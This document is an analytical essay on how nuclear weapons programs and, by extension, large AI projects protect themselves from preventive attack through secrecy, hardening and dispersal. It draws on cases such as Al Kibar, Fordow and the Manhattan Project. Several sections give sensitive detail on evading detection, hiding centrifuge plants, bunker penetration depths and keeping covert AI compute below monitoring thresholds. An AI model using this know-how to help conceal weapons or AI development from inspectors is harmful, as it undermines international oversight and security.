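# Secrecy, hardening and dispersal as protection for weapons programs and AI projects facing attack

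## What a threatened program must protect, and the three ways to do it

A state building a decisive weapon can protect the unfinished work from a rival's attack in three ways. Secrecy hides a site's existence, location or purpose from the attacker. Hardening makes a known site more difficult to destroy, through depth, rock, concrete or active defenses such as anti-aircraft missiles. Dispersal spreads the work over several sites, which may duplicate one another or each carry out one stage of the same process. Governments have used all three since the 1940s, mostly for nuclear programs, and the same choices now arise for large artificial intelligence projects.

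They guard against preventive strikes, attacks meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and the early 2010s on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. His list runs from a failed British commando raid in 1942 on the Norsk Hydro plant in German-occupied Norway, which made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, to Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Some attacks were only partly preventive. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Other governments came close to attacking but held back. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last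 minute.

### The window of vulnerability

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and making it is usually a program's largest industrial task. A program can enrich uranium, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, from under 1 percent in natural uranium to around 90 percent in weapons-grade material. Modern programs do this with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one while the uranium is in gas form. A program can also use a production reactor to turn some of the uranium in the reactor's fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant then extracts.

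All this takes years. According to a count by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, summarized in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, all seven states that tried for the bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s got it, after seven years on average. Of the ten attempts since 1970, three succeeded, and the average time rose to seventeen years. That average rests on very few cases, and the slowdown can't be attributed only to hiding from attack. Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that technical success in this field depends as much on politics as on engineering.

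For part of those years, the program is in a window of vulnerability, advanced enough to provoke an attack but not yet able to survive or deter one. Scholars disagree about how dangerous this window is, because a state close to a bomb can threaten to finish it if attacked. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a theoretical study of such threats, concludes that near-weapons capability can bring security, but only along a path "rife with obstacles". Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, tested that theory on Iran. The theory sets three conditions for success: the state can produce fissile material, the stakes for it are high, and its program is not clearly for weapons. Brewer finds that Iran met all three, yet Israel and the United States still bombed it in June 2025.

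Brewer's explanation is partly that Israel probably doubted Iran would carry out its threat to finish a weapon, and trusted its own intelligence to reveal any rush to do so before Iran could succeed. Such a threat does little to deter an attacker that expects to detect the attempt and stop it. But Iran is a single case, and Brewer also points to Israel's greater willingness to take risks after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and to a change of president in Washington.

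In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. They found no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. The decision depended instead on how threatening the future weapon looked. Fuhrmann notes, though, that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because the military consequences seemed too severe. The pattern changes once a state has finished weapons. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, observes that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it has ended in a disarming strike.

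Some states get through the period when their programs are vulnerable to attack without relying on secrecy or hardened sites. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, sorts the ways of pursuing a bomb into sprinting, hiding, sheltered pursuit and hedging. Major powers can sprint openly because nobody can stop them. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were each sheltered by a stronger state that had reasons to tolerate the program. Hedgers stop short of a weapon but keep the option open, as Iran did. Physical protection matters most to a state with neither great-power strength nor a patron, and to a hedger whose rivals no longer believe it will stop short of a weapon.

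### The attacker's chain of tasks

A preventive strike succeeds only if the attacker learns that the program exists, locates the sites, reaches them, destroys the things that matter there, and then prevents rebuilding. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt, 2025), written three months before the June 2025 strikes, asks whether planners could find all the enriched uranium, all the enrichment plants (including undeclared ones), the key personnel, and whatever material and components Iran had hidden beforehand. It also asks whether they could keep up the intelligence effort for years afterwards.

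| Attacker's task | What the attacker needs | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the program exists | Informants, intercepted messages, purchase records | Secrecy |
| Locate its sites | Satellite images, defectors, inspectors' reports | Secrecy; dispersal, which adds sites to find |
| Reach them | Aircraft, missiles, saboteurs or malicious software | Hardening, in the form of air defenses and guards |
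| Destroy what matters | Powerful enough weapons and knowledge of the layout | Hardening, by depth and rock; dispersal into duplicates |
| Prevent rebuilding | Continued intelligence and the will to strike again | Secrecy at new sites; dispersal of spare equipment and staff |

In 1981 Iraq's nuclear program depended on one reactor, Osiraq, which stood above ground at a known location. Israel destroyed it in a single air raid. By the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq had many more facilities. The United States bombed a number of them heavily, but many bombs missed, and Fuhrmann reports that some sites escaped partly because Washington did not know they existed or where they were. United Nations inspectors later found and eliminated much of what the bombing had left.

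An attack's failure at one link may only postpone the damage. The uranium enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah survived the 1991 war largely intact, but American cruise missiles hit it in January 1993. The Allies returned to Norsk Hydro after the failed raid of 1942, and an air attack in November 1943 set production back by a few months.

Bombing is only one way to attack a program. Alongside limited military strikes, *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* lists cyberstrikes, electronic warfare, assassination and sabotage, which can bypass a barrier that would stop a bomb. In April 2021, an explosion cut the electricity to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and, according to Eisenstadt, destroyed or damaged thousands of centrifuges. Strategists use the term "functional defeat" for disabling a buried site by hitting its entrances, power, air or cooling without destroying its halls.

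Finished arsenals rely on much the same protections. Ludvik's article reviews work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that hardening, concealment and redundancy have kept nuclear forces safe from a first strike, but that accurate weapons now undermine hardening and better sensors undermine concealment. An unfinished program is harder to protect than an arsenal. A few surviving missiles may be enough to retaliate, but a surviving workshop has to keep working, possibly for years, while the attacker looks for it.

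### What each method gives away

Each method has a drawback that helps the attacker in some other way. Burial protects a site but requires construction that outsiders can see. Extra sites give the attacker more to find and hit, but they need more people and shipments, any of which may expose the program. Secrecy can spare a site from attack altogether, but it limits the site's size and the speed of the work.

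Analysts call any observable trace of a facility its signature, such as excavated rock, waste heat, power lines, purchases or the movements of staff. *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (National Research Council, 2005) counts a structure as deep underground when at least 20 meters of soil or rock cover the roof of its working space. Digging to that depth leaves a strong signature because it requires roads and portals and produces spoil. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes a recent example near Behjatabad in central Iran, where visible work began in December 2025. Satellite images showed a new road the next month, a first tunnel by April, and at least four active tunnel entrances and a perimeter wall by late November 2026. The digging gave away the site's location, but the images did not establish its purpose.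 One analyst thought it resembled a missile base, while the think tank that published the images would not rule out a nuclear use.

Shipments can be as exposed as buildings. After repeated attacks on the Norsk Hydro plant, Germany tried in 1944 to move heavy water and related equipment out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

The main drawback of secrecy is delay. Eisenstadt estimated that Iran, working fast after a strike, could be enriching uranium on a meaningful scale again in one to two years, but would need much longer if it went slowly enough to avoid detection. Secrecy also rarely succeeds outright. *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer 2024), a review of Narang's later book of the same title, reports Narang's count that ten states tried to develop a bomb in secret and only South Africa managed it.

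### What a program can replace, and what it cannot

Protection is expensive, so a program has to decide what most deserves it. That depends on what matters most for reconstitution, which means using the surviving people, material, equipment and knowledge to rebuild the program after an attack. Buildings matter least. Ordinary machinery often survives attack. American investigators who studied the bombing of Germany after the Second World War found that heavy machine tools buried under tons of debris often went back into use fairly quickly. German oil plants that bombing had completely shut down were producing again within a few weeks. Inspectors in Iraq after 1991 found many machine tools in poor condition from war damage and repeated moves, but judged that refurbishment could improve them.

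Specialized equipment is harder to replace, especially when it comes from abroad. In October 2024 Israel hit twelve planetary mixers, imported Chinese machines that Iran used to make solid rocket fuel. Eisenstadt reports that missile output fell from two a day to one a week, and that Israel expected the repair to take a year or more. Centrifuges are delicate, though a small clandestine plant might need only a few hundred advanced ones. Eisenstadt estimates that rebuilding a production reactor, or switching to enrichment instead, would take five to seven years or longer.

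Fissile material is the hardest loss to replace because it takes a plant years to produce. It is also compact and easy to move and store, and an attacker has to account for nearly all of it. When Eisenstadt wrote, Iran held enough enriched uranium for about twenty bombs. He estimated that even the exceptional destruction rates Israel had recently achieved against missiles and missile factories, 80 to 90 percent, could leave enough for two or three. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent survived the 2025 strikes in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

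Skilled people take a long time to train, and they are hard to protect because they have to live somewhere and travel to work. They also keep their knowledge when a laboratory is destroyed, as Iraq's nuclear scientists did in the 1991 war.

An attacker must also consider what those people will do next, and scholars disagree about what happened after the attack on Osiraq. Eisenstadt credits the 1981 raid with a significant delay, which gave later events time to intervene. According to an analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq had meant the reactor to build up know-how, not to produce plutonium for weapons, and the raid set off a far more determined effort that brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon by 1991. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Israel closed off one path and Iraq then put more effort into another that was harder to find and had no single point of failure.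 The raid looks more successful if judged by the loss of the reactor than by how close Iraq was to a bomb ten years later.

### The equivalent parts of an AI project

The things an AI project must protect include its capacity to train and run models. Training means building a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Inference means running the trained model to answer questions or carry out work. At large scale, both depend on accelerator chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI requires. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centers that need large amounts of electricity and cooling. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, and judge that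 outside detection becomes much harder below roughly that size.

Two kinds of proposal would give governments a reason to search for such sites. One is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The other is the kind of international agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten study, under which monitors would have to find any covert project, meaning AI development hidden from rival states or inspectors.

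Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A developer can copy weights like any other file, so a copy stored elsewhere survives if the data center is destroyed, whereas a nuclear program that loses its enriched uranium has to make more. But running the weights requires chips, and a project still in training needs a great many.

Chips are therefore the closest thing an AI project has to rare equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They raise the point because such a concentrated supply chain lets monitors track new chips. It would also slow a state trying to replace chips lost in an attack if it could no longer buy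 from those suppliers.

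## How secrecy works and why it keeps programs small and slow

If secrecy holds, the attacker never finds the program, and the state does not need to bury its plants or build spare ones. But secrecy keeps programs small and slow, because most of what would make them bigger or faster, such as extra staff, suppliers and electricity, leaves traces a rival can find.

### How outsiders find hidden work

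Intelligence services and inspectors look for hidden programs through purchases, people, emissions, images and communications. Purchases are a risk because few states make everything they need, and a supplier or shipper learns something about the program from every foreign order. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market, offered to help Iraq. Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Iran and Libya bought from him, and investigators later traced Iran's first centrifuge blueprints and components to his network. A larger plant needs more orders, and a plant that runs for years also needs spare parts.

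People can talk, defect or take photographs, and analysts may recognize a visiting foreign expert. The risk of a leak grows with each new employee and each year the program runs.

Emissions depend on the process. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, releases more of the radioactive gas krypton-85 the more fuel it handles. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* found that the high level of krypton-85 already in the atmosphere quickly masks a small plant's releases. Finding such a plant with fixed monitoring stations would take a dense network. The panel thought a proposal for large-scale air sampling at random locations was more promising, since it could reveal significant reprocessing within the time needed to separate one bomb's worth of plutonium. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon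 Programs* (2016) reported that nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system, because of high costs, limited detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals.

Satellite images show buildings, roads and power lines, which tend to grow with a program's output. The images are most useful to an analyst who already knows roughly where to look. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) notes that images with one-meter resolution show the production areas at Pakistan's Kahuta plant, but that finding an unknown centrifuge plant requires other information first. An opposition group supplied that information for Iran's Natanz plant.

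Finally, sites, suppliers and foreign partners have to communicate, and a rival can store messages it can't yet read and may decrypt them years later. In 1949, British and American codebreakers used old Soviet cables they had decrypted to identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the wartime American bomb project. Analysts can also go back to archived satellite images and see that something they once ignored was part of a program.

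### A model of leaks from insiders

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to put numbers on the risk from people. He wanted to know whether very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. His formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that each of them exposes it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that all N people keep the secret for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats that figure as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that happen independently of one another. The chance of no leak in t years is then exp(−rate × t), and L is one minus that.

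He estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Exposed secret | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
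| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest value, the chance of a leak among 1,000 insiders is about 0.4 percent each year and 2 percent over five years. Among 100,000 insiders, it is about 34 percent each year and 81 percent over five years. At the FBI value, even 1,000 insiders would have a 66 percent chance of a leak over five years.

When the yearly risk is low, L is close to p × N × t, so it depends on the total number of person-years. Grimes calculated that keeping the risk below 5 percent limits a secret to about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten or 628 for twenty, which is roughly 12,500 person-years in each case. In this model, giving the same work to half as many people for twice as long does not lower the risk. To lower it, a government has to do less work or tell fewer people what the work is for. Slowing down does more to reduce power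 lines and waste heat, which depend on how much equipment is running at once.

### How far to trust the model

Grimes drew all three cases from secrets that failed. Secrets that held leave no data, so p could be too high. He acknowledges this but expects his other choices to outweigh it. Counting the agency's entire staff for PRISM, for example, lowers p because far fewer people would have known of the program. His highest estimate is still about sixty times his lowest, so "4 in a million" is better read as a guess that favors the secret-keepers than as a measurement.

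A weapons program also differs from the three cases in some ways that make exposure less likely and others that make it more likely. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", meaning that people are more likely to expose a secret when they lose little and gain a lot by doing so. In all three of Grimes's cases, the secret was exposed by whistleblowers who objected to what their institutions were doing and who lived in a democracy. A weapons scientist in a police state risks far worse punishment and may be proud of the work. But a foreign intelligence service can offer that scientist money or refuge.

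The value of N is just as uncertain. Grimes notes that N includes only people who understand the secret. If a program employs 100,000 people but only 1,000 of them know its purpose, the five-year risk on his lowest estimate is 2 percent rather than 81 percent.

Grimes counts only leaks by insiders. His largest omission is the rival's intelligence service, which also reads shipping records, intercepts messages and tries to recruit staff, so the true risk is higher than L. But he also assumes that a single leak is fatal, which is often too pessimistic for a weapons site, since a rival may learn that something is going on without knowing what or where.

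### The Manhattan Project

The American program that built the first atomic bombs employed more than 100,000 people at its peak in the Second World War. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, who says that one enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 workers at its wartime peak, had forty-four acres under one roof and, by 1945, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

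Keeping such a project secret took unusual powers. The government built closed towns for its workers in remote places, and General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, divided the work so that most employees knew only what their own task required. This limits what a machine operator can reveal, but it is less useful against someone who needs the details to do their job. The two most important spies, Fuchs and Ted Hall, were both physicists. Each gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first nuclear test. Getting the design from two sources reassured them that it was not American disinformation.

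Other spies passed on plant designs for Oak Ridge, a tiny sample of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. About 10,000 pages of technical material reached Moscow. Spies were harder to catch because several agencies shared the job, and the project needed scientists too badly to be choosy about whom it hired. At Grimes's lowest estimate, 100,000 insiders would be expected to produce about one leak in three years. At least half a dozen people spied on the bomb project, even though far fewer than 100,000 knew what it was for.

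None of this led to an attack on the plants. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and it wanted designs so that it could copy the bomb. A state planning a preventive strike mainly needs to know what a site is for and where it is, and a plant as large as the one at Oak Ridge would be very difficult to hide from modern satellites.

Even the official silence ended quickly. On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a detailed account of the project. It did so partly to define what people could discuss, because journalists were investigating and tens of thousands of former employees had stories to tell. Groves believed that only the most advanced technical secrets were worth keeping. His critics answered that a general outline of what had worked would save a rival much time, and Soviet engineers did use the report as a guide and checklist.

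### Why centrifuge plants are easier to hide than reactors

The Oak Ridge plant used gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method that needs hundreds or thousands of large compressors. Wood and colleagues put the power demand of such plants at 10,000 watts per square meter of floor. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, comparable to an ordinary food-service building, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out by its heat. Because most of a centrifuge plant's pipes run below atmospheric pressure, leaks release little uranium gas. That gas is undetectable more than a few kilometers away, so air sampling is impractical unless inspectors already know roughly where the plant is.

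The total power demand is small too. Habib estimates that a plant making 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, roughly one bomb's worth, would need about 1,000 centrifuges of Pakistan's P-2 type, 500 square meters of floor and 200 kilowatts of electricity. That is a fiftieth of the 10 megawatts that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. The plant would use 400 watts per square meter, which is more than the typical figure but one twenty-fifth of what a diffusion plant uses per square meter.

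In the passage quoted by the blog post, Kemp describes a plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it for as little as $20 million in 2014. If fifty people knew about such a plant for ten years, the risk of a leak would be about 0.2 percent by Grimes's lowest estimate.

American officials foresaw this problem. In a now-declassified 1960 study, Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small clandestine centrifuge plant for a few weapons (National Security Archive, 2012). Soon afterwards, a Union Carbide team of no more than fifteen people built and ran a set of connected centrifuges within fifteen months. Commission staff judged the reactor route harder to hide. It also needed more labor, more uranium and more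 specialized equipment.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, goes further, arguing that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials. If he is right, a state can avoid much of the risk of exposure that comes with buying abroad. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the remaining obstacle is managing a research program, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do.

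Small plants are easier to hide, but they produce less. A plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year needs six years to supply six bombs. A government can shorten the wait by adding centrifuges, but then it needs more parts, staff and power, which make the plant harder to hide.

A reactor is harder to hide. Splitting uranium gives off heat for as long as the reactor runs, and something has to carry it away. The reactor also needs heavy shielding and a separate reprocessing plant. But a reactor under construction gives off no heat, and Syria came close to finishing one in secret.

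### The reactor at Al Kibar

The fullest public account of the Syrian project is the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The officials said nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea probably began as early as 1997. Senior figures from North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon visited Syria several times before construction of the reactor started in 2001 in the eastern desert, near the Euphrates River. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site.

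By 2003 American analysts thought the two countries were probably working on something nuclear, but they did not know what or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. A search of satellite images then turned up a large unidentified building in a remote spot near Al Kibar. The images showed no massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system, and older images didn't help because the only good ones were taken after the exterior was complete.

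Syria hid the building in a canyon, behind an earth mound that blocked the view from below. Thin outer walls and a false roof disguised an outline that would otherwise have resembled the Yongbyon reactor. Pipes brought river water to an underground tank. All the protective measures the officials described were forms of concealment. Anti-aircraft batteries would have shown any analyst that the building mattered, so a state relying on disguise has a reason to leave a site without visible defenses.

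The disguise failed in the spring of 2007, when the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs of the building's interior and exterior, some taken before the outer walls went up. The officials would not say who took them. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to satellite images, and recognized a reactor vessel with control-rod and refueling tubes arranged in the same way as those at Yongbyon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* notes that American intelligence had not concluded that the building was a reactor until it had the photographs.

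By early August the pump house and pipeline looked complete from outside, and the officials believed the reactor could start at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Washington had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force, but Israel decided not to wait. On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before Syria had loaded any fuel. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "damaged beyond repair".

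Syria then tried to hide the evidence. Crews worked at night and under tarpaulins, and on October 10 they blew up what was left of the building. The demolition exposed the reinforced concrete structures at the building's core, which matched the photographs. Workers buried the remains and put up a new building on top. President Assad denied that the site had been nuclear.

The American account comes from officials with a case to make, but they acknowledged that they had only low confidence that the reactor was for weapons. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but they had found no reprocessing plant in the area and no sign of work on a bomb design. It is clearer that secrecy protected the reactor through about six years of construction. Once concealment failed, Syria lost the project in one night, because it had no second reactor and had not built the first under rock.

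### South Africa and the record of hiding

Of the ten secret programs Narang counts, only South Africa's succeeded. The country made six bombs, decided in 1989 to dismantle them, and did so. It did not admit to having made them until 1993.

South Africa's secrecy was far from complete. From 1975 the United States and other governments pressed it to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all its facilities to inspection. In 1977 it backed down from a planned "cold" test, one without a nuclear explosion, but it resisted the other demands and went on to build the bombs. Foreign governments therefore knew enough to worry, but none attacked. South Africa had no nearby rival with Israel's motive and air power, so its experience is a weak guide to how a similar program would fare in the Middle East.

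Narang argues that states hide their nuclear weapons programs because they lack a better option. As Switzer summarizes the theory, a state's choice of how to pursue a bomb depends on the threats it faces, its alliances, agreement at home about wanting a bomb, its vulnerability to outside intervention and whether a great power will protect it. The states left with hiding are pariahs and those, like Taiwan and South Korea, caught between nuclear superpowers. If hiding fails, it invites violent reprisals and crippling sanctions. Switzer considers the theory a useful rule of thumb rather than a testable statistical model.

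Only one hidden program in ten succeeded, but some of the others failed for reasons other than rivals catching them in time. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* describes three decades of repeated failure in Libya before the regime gave up in late 2003, and argues that Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The count may also miss states that hid a program, abandoned it and were never found out.

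Discovery does not always lead to action, either. Sokolski, in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), argues that governments often have intelligence about a weapons program and choose not to use it. He writes that the United States did not act on what it knew about Khan's activities in Pakistan and was very late to act on North Korea's uranium enrichment. Both Pakistan and North Korea, however, had great-power protection, which a state that relies on hiding its program lacks.

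States with little industry may also need foreign help, which can expose a program. In a 1960 study, Union Carbide estimated that a country such as Egypt or Cuba at the time could produce weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges in about eight years, but only with help from an advanced country, and that it would struggle to keep the plant completely secret. Kemp's work suggests that centrifuge programs have since come to need less help. Syria still needed it when it began building a reactor at Al Kibar, and its North Korean partners' visits and purchases were among the first clues that American intelligence had.

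## What burial protects against and what digging reveals

Once Israel knew about the reactor at Al Kibar, Syria had no way to protect it. A state that buries a plant accepts that a rival may find it and relies on the rock to keep it intact. Many states have buried facilities for this reason. *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2005 study of earth-penetrating weapons, reports that American intelligence had identified about 10,000 hardened or buried sites in the territory of potential adversaries. Many were shallow bunkers covered by the equivalent of less than three meters of concrete, but many command posts and missile tunnels lay 100 to 400 meters down, and a few were as deep as 700 meters.

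### How a penetrating bomb works

A bomb that explodes on the surface loses most of its energy to the air. A penetrating bomb has a thick steel case and a delayed fuse, so its momentum drives it into the ground before it explodes. More of the energy then goes into the rock as a shock wave, which can collapse a hall or wreck delicate machinery some distance below the bomb. But the wave weakens quickly. Schiff explains in *Nuclear Bunker Busters*, a personal blog post, that the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so doubling that distance takes eight times the energy.

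To estimate how deep a bomb will go, the National Research Council used an equation that the engineer C. W. Young first published in 1967 and that later researchers checked against large-scale tests. Leaving out its constants and minor corrections, it is:

depth ∝ S × N × (m/A)^0.7 × V

Here m/A is the bomb's weight divided by its cross-sectional area, V is its speed on impact, N depends on the shape of the nose, and S depends on the ground and is measured in tests. A heavy, narrow bomb goes deeper because it has more momentum behind each square centimeter of its nose. Doubling the weight per unit of area adds about 60 percent to the depth, and doubling the speed roughly doubles it. Speed is limited because the bomb has to survive the impact and because a very heavy one can only fall from an aircraft.

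The type of ground has the largest effect on how deep a bomb goes. The Council gave S a value of 8 for silty clay, 1.3 for low-strength rock and 0.76 for medium-strength rock, so the same bomb goes about ten times deeper in the clay than in medium-strength rock. For a hypothetical 2,668-kilogram bomb hitting at 500 meters per second, the equation gives a depth of 79 meters in the clay, 12.8 meters in low-strength rock and 7.5 meters in medium-strength rock.

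Those results assume uniform ground, which is rare. Most rock has layers, joints and fractures, and the Council called this variation the greatest source of uncertainty in predicting depth. Bombs in some tests went up to 50 percent deeper than predicted. Fractures can also deflect a bomb from its path or disperse its blast.

### How deep the GBU-57 can go

The largest American penetrating bomb is the GBU-57, or Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which only the B-2 bomber carries. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists it at 12,300 kilograms and 80 centimeters across, and notes that sources differ slightly. That is about 24,500 kilograms per square meter of cross-section, almost the same as the Council's hypothetical bomb, so by Young's equation the two should reach similar depths at the same speed. The GBU-57 is more than four times as heavy, but it is also wider, so the extra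 weight adds little depth. Its larger size does leave room for 2.4 tonnes of explosive.

In June 2025 a reporter did this calculation for Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025) and got 7.9 meters in medium-strength rock. Press graphics at the time showed the bomb reaching about 60 meters. That number also appears in Scientific American's *Why This Is the Only Bomb That Could Destroy Iran's Nuclear Bunker* (2025), which cites a 2012 briefing for Congress. The published figures can't all be right:

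| Depth | Material | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Silty clay | Michigan Public, calculated |
| 61 m | Concrete or bedrock with a strength of 5,000 pounds per square inch | Scientific American, citing the briefing |
| 18 m | Concrete of about the same strength | Quoted by Schiff |
| 7.9 m | Medium-strength rock | Michigan Public, calculated |
| 2.4 m | Concrete twice as strong | Quoted by Schiff |

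Two of these figures, 61 and 18 meters, are for material of the same strength. Someone may have confused feet with meters, since 18 meters is about 60 feet. Schiff adds that doubling the concrete's strength should halve the depth, not cut it from 18 meters to 2.4. He concludes that the 61-meter figure must refer to soil, and that the bomb goes less than 20 meters into rock.

The calculated depths are uncertain too, because the bomb's impact speed is classified. Scientific American estimates an impact energy of 800 to 900 megajoules, which implies a speed of about 350 meters per second. At that speed, Young's equation gives a depth about a third less than at 500 meters per second. But the U.S. Air Force has upgraded the bomb several times, and the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* assumes that later versions go deeper. The Air Force's official fact sheet, *Massive Ordnance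 Penetrator* (2015), gives no depth.

Penetration of roughly 5 to 20 meters of rock per bomb fits this evidence better than 61 meters. An attacker can go deeper by dropping several bombs on one spot, so that each breaks up rock for the next. Even a bomb that penetrated 61 meters would not reach the halls at Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant near Qom, which lie under 80 to 90 meters of rock.

### Going deeper than any bomb

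The defender has the advantage. Raymond Jeanloz, who co-wrote the 2005 study, told Michigan Public that digging deeper is cheaper and easier than building a weapon to penetrate that far. A tunneler can add 50 meters of cover by starting lower on a mountainside, but a bomb's size is limited because it has to fit inside an aircraft.

Nuclear weapons can destroy much deeper targets. The Council's study found that a nuclear weapon needs far less power to destroy a deep bunker if it explodes underground rather than at the surface. But according to *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a news release about the study, no nuclear weapon could penetrate deep enough to avoid mass casualties at ground level, and one used in a heavily populated area could kill a million people or more.

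The fallout is unavoidable because no penetrator can go deep enough to contain the explosion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* puts the depth needed to contain even a one-kiloton explosion at about 100 meters at the Nevada Test Site and about 60 meters in dry hard rock. An attacker trying to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons would have to use one itself, and spread radioactive debris over the rival's territory and perhaps its neighbors'. A government that buries a plant beyond the reach of conventional bombs can reasonably expect most attackers not to do that.

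### Why depth alone does not keep a site working

A buried plant still depends on the surface. Staff and supplies have to get in, the air needs replacing, and electricity usually arrives by cable. Machines turn most of the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed. An attacker who cannot reach the underground halls can try to stop the plant from working by cutting these connections, an approach called functional defeat.

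American planners had adopted this idea by the 1990s. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*, one weapons expert conceded that conventional bombs could not destroy a hardened tunnel complex over a large area, but thought each one probably had "a collection of Achilles' heels". Another said planners had to target a facility's entrances rather than try to smash the facility itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Earth Penetrator Weapons* lists power supplies, ventilation systems and exits as targets for precision bombs or special forces.

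The simplest way to attack a buried site is to collapse its entrances, because they are visible and have far less rock over them than the halls do. This traps whatever is inside and keeps out staff, spare parts and raw material. But the owner can dig out the entrances or cut new ones, so the attacker has to keep watching and may have to strike again.

Attacks on ventilation can do more. Without fresh air, people can't work underground for long, and diesel generators can't run. An air shaft is also an opening through the rock that would otherwise stop a bomb. When the United States attacked Fordow in June 2025, it aimed at two ventilation shafts. In a briefing transcribed by Iran Watch (*Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman*, 2025), General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first bomb at each shaft broke off a concrete cap and the next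 four went down the shaft. He was defending the raid against press reports that it had done little damage.

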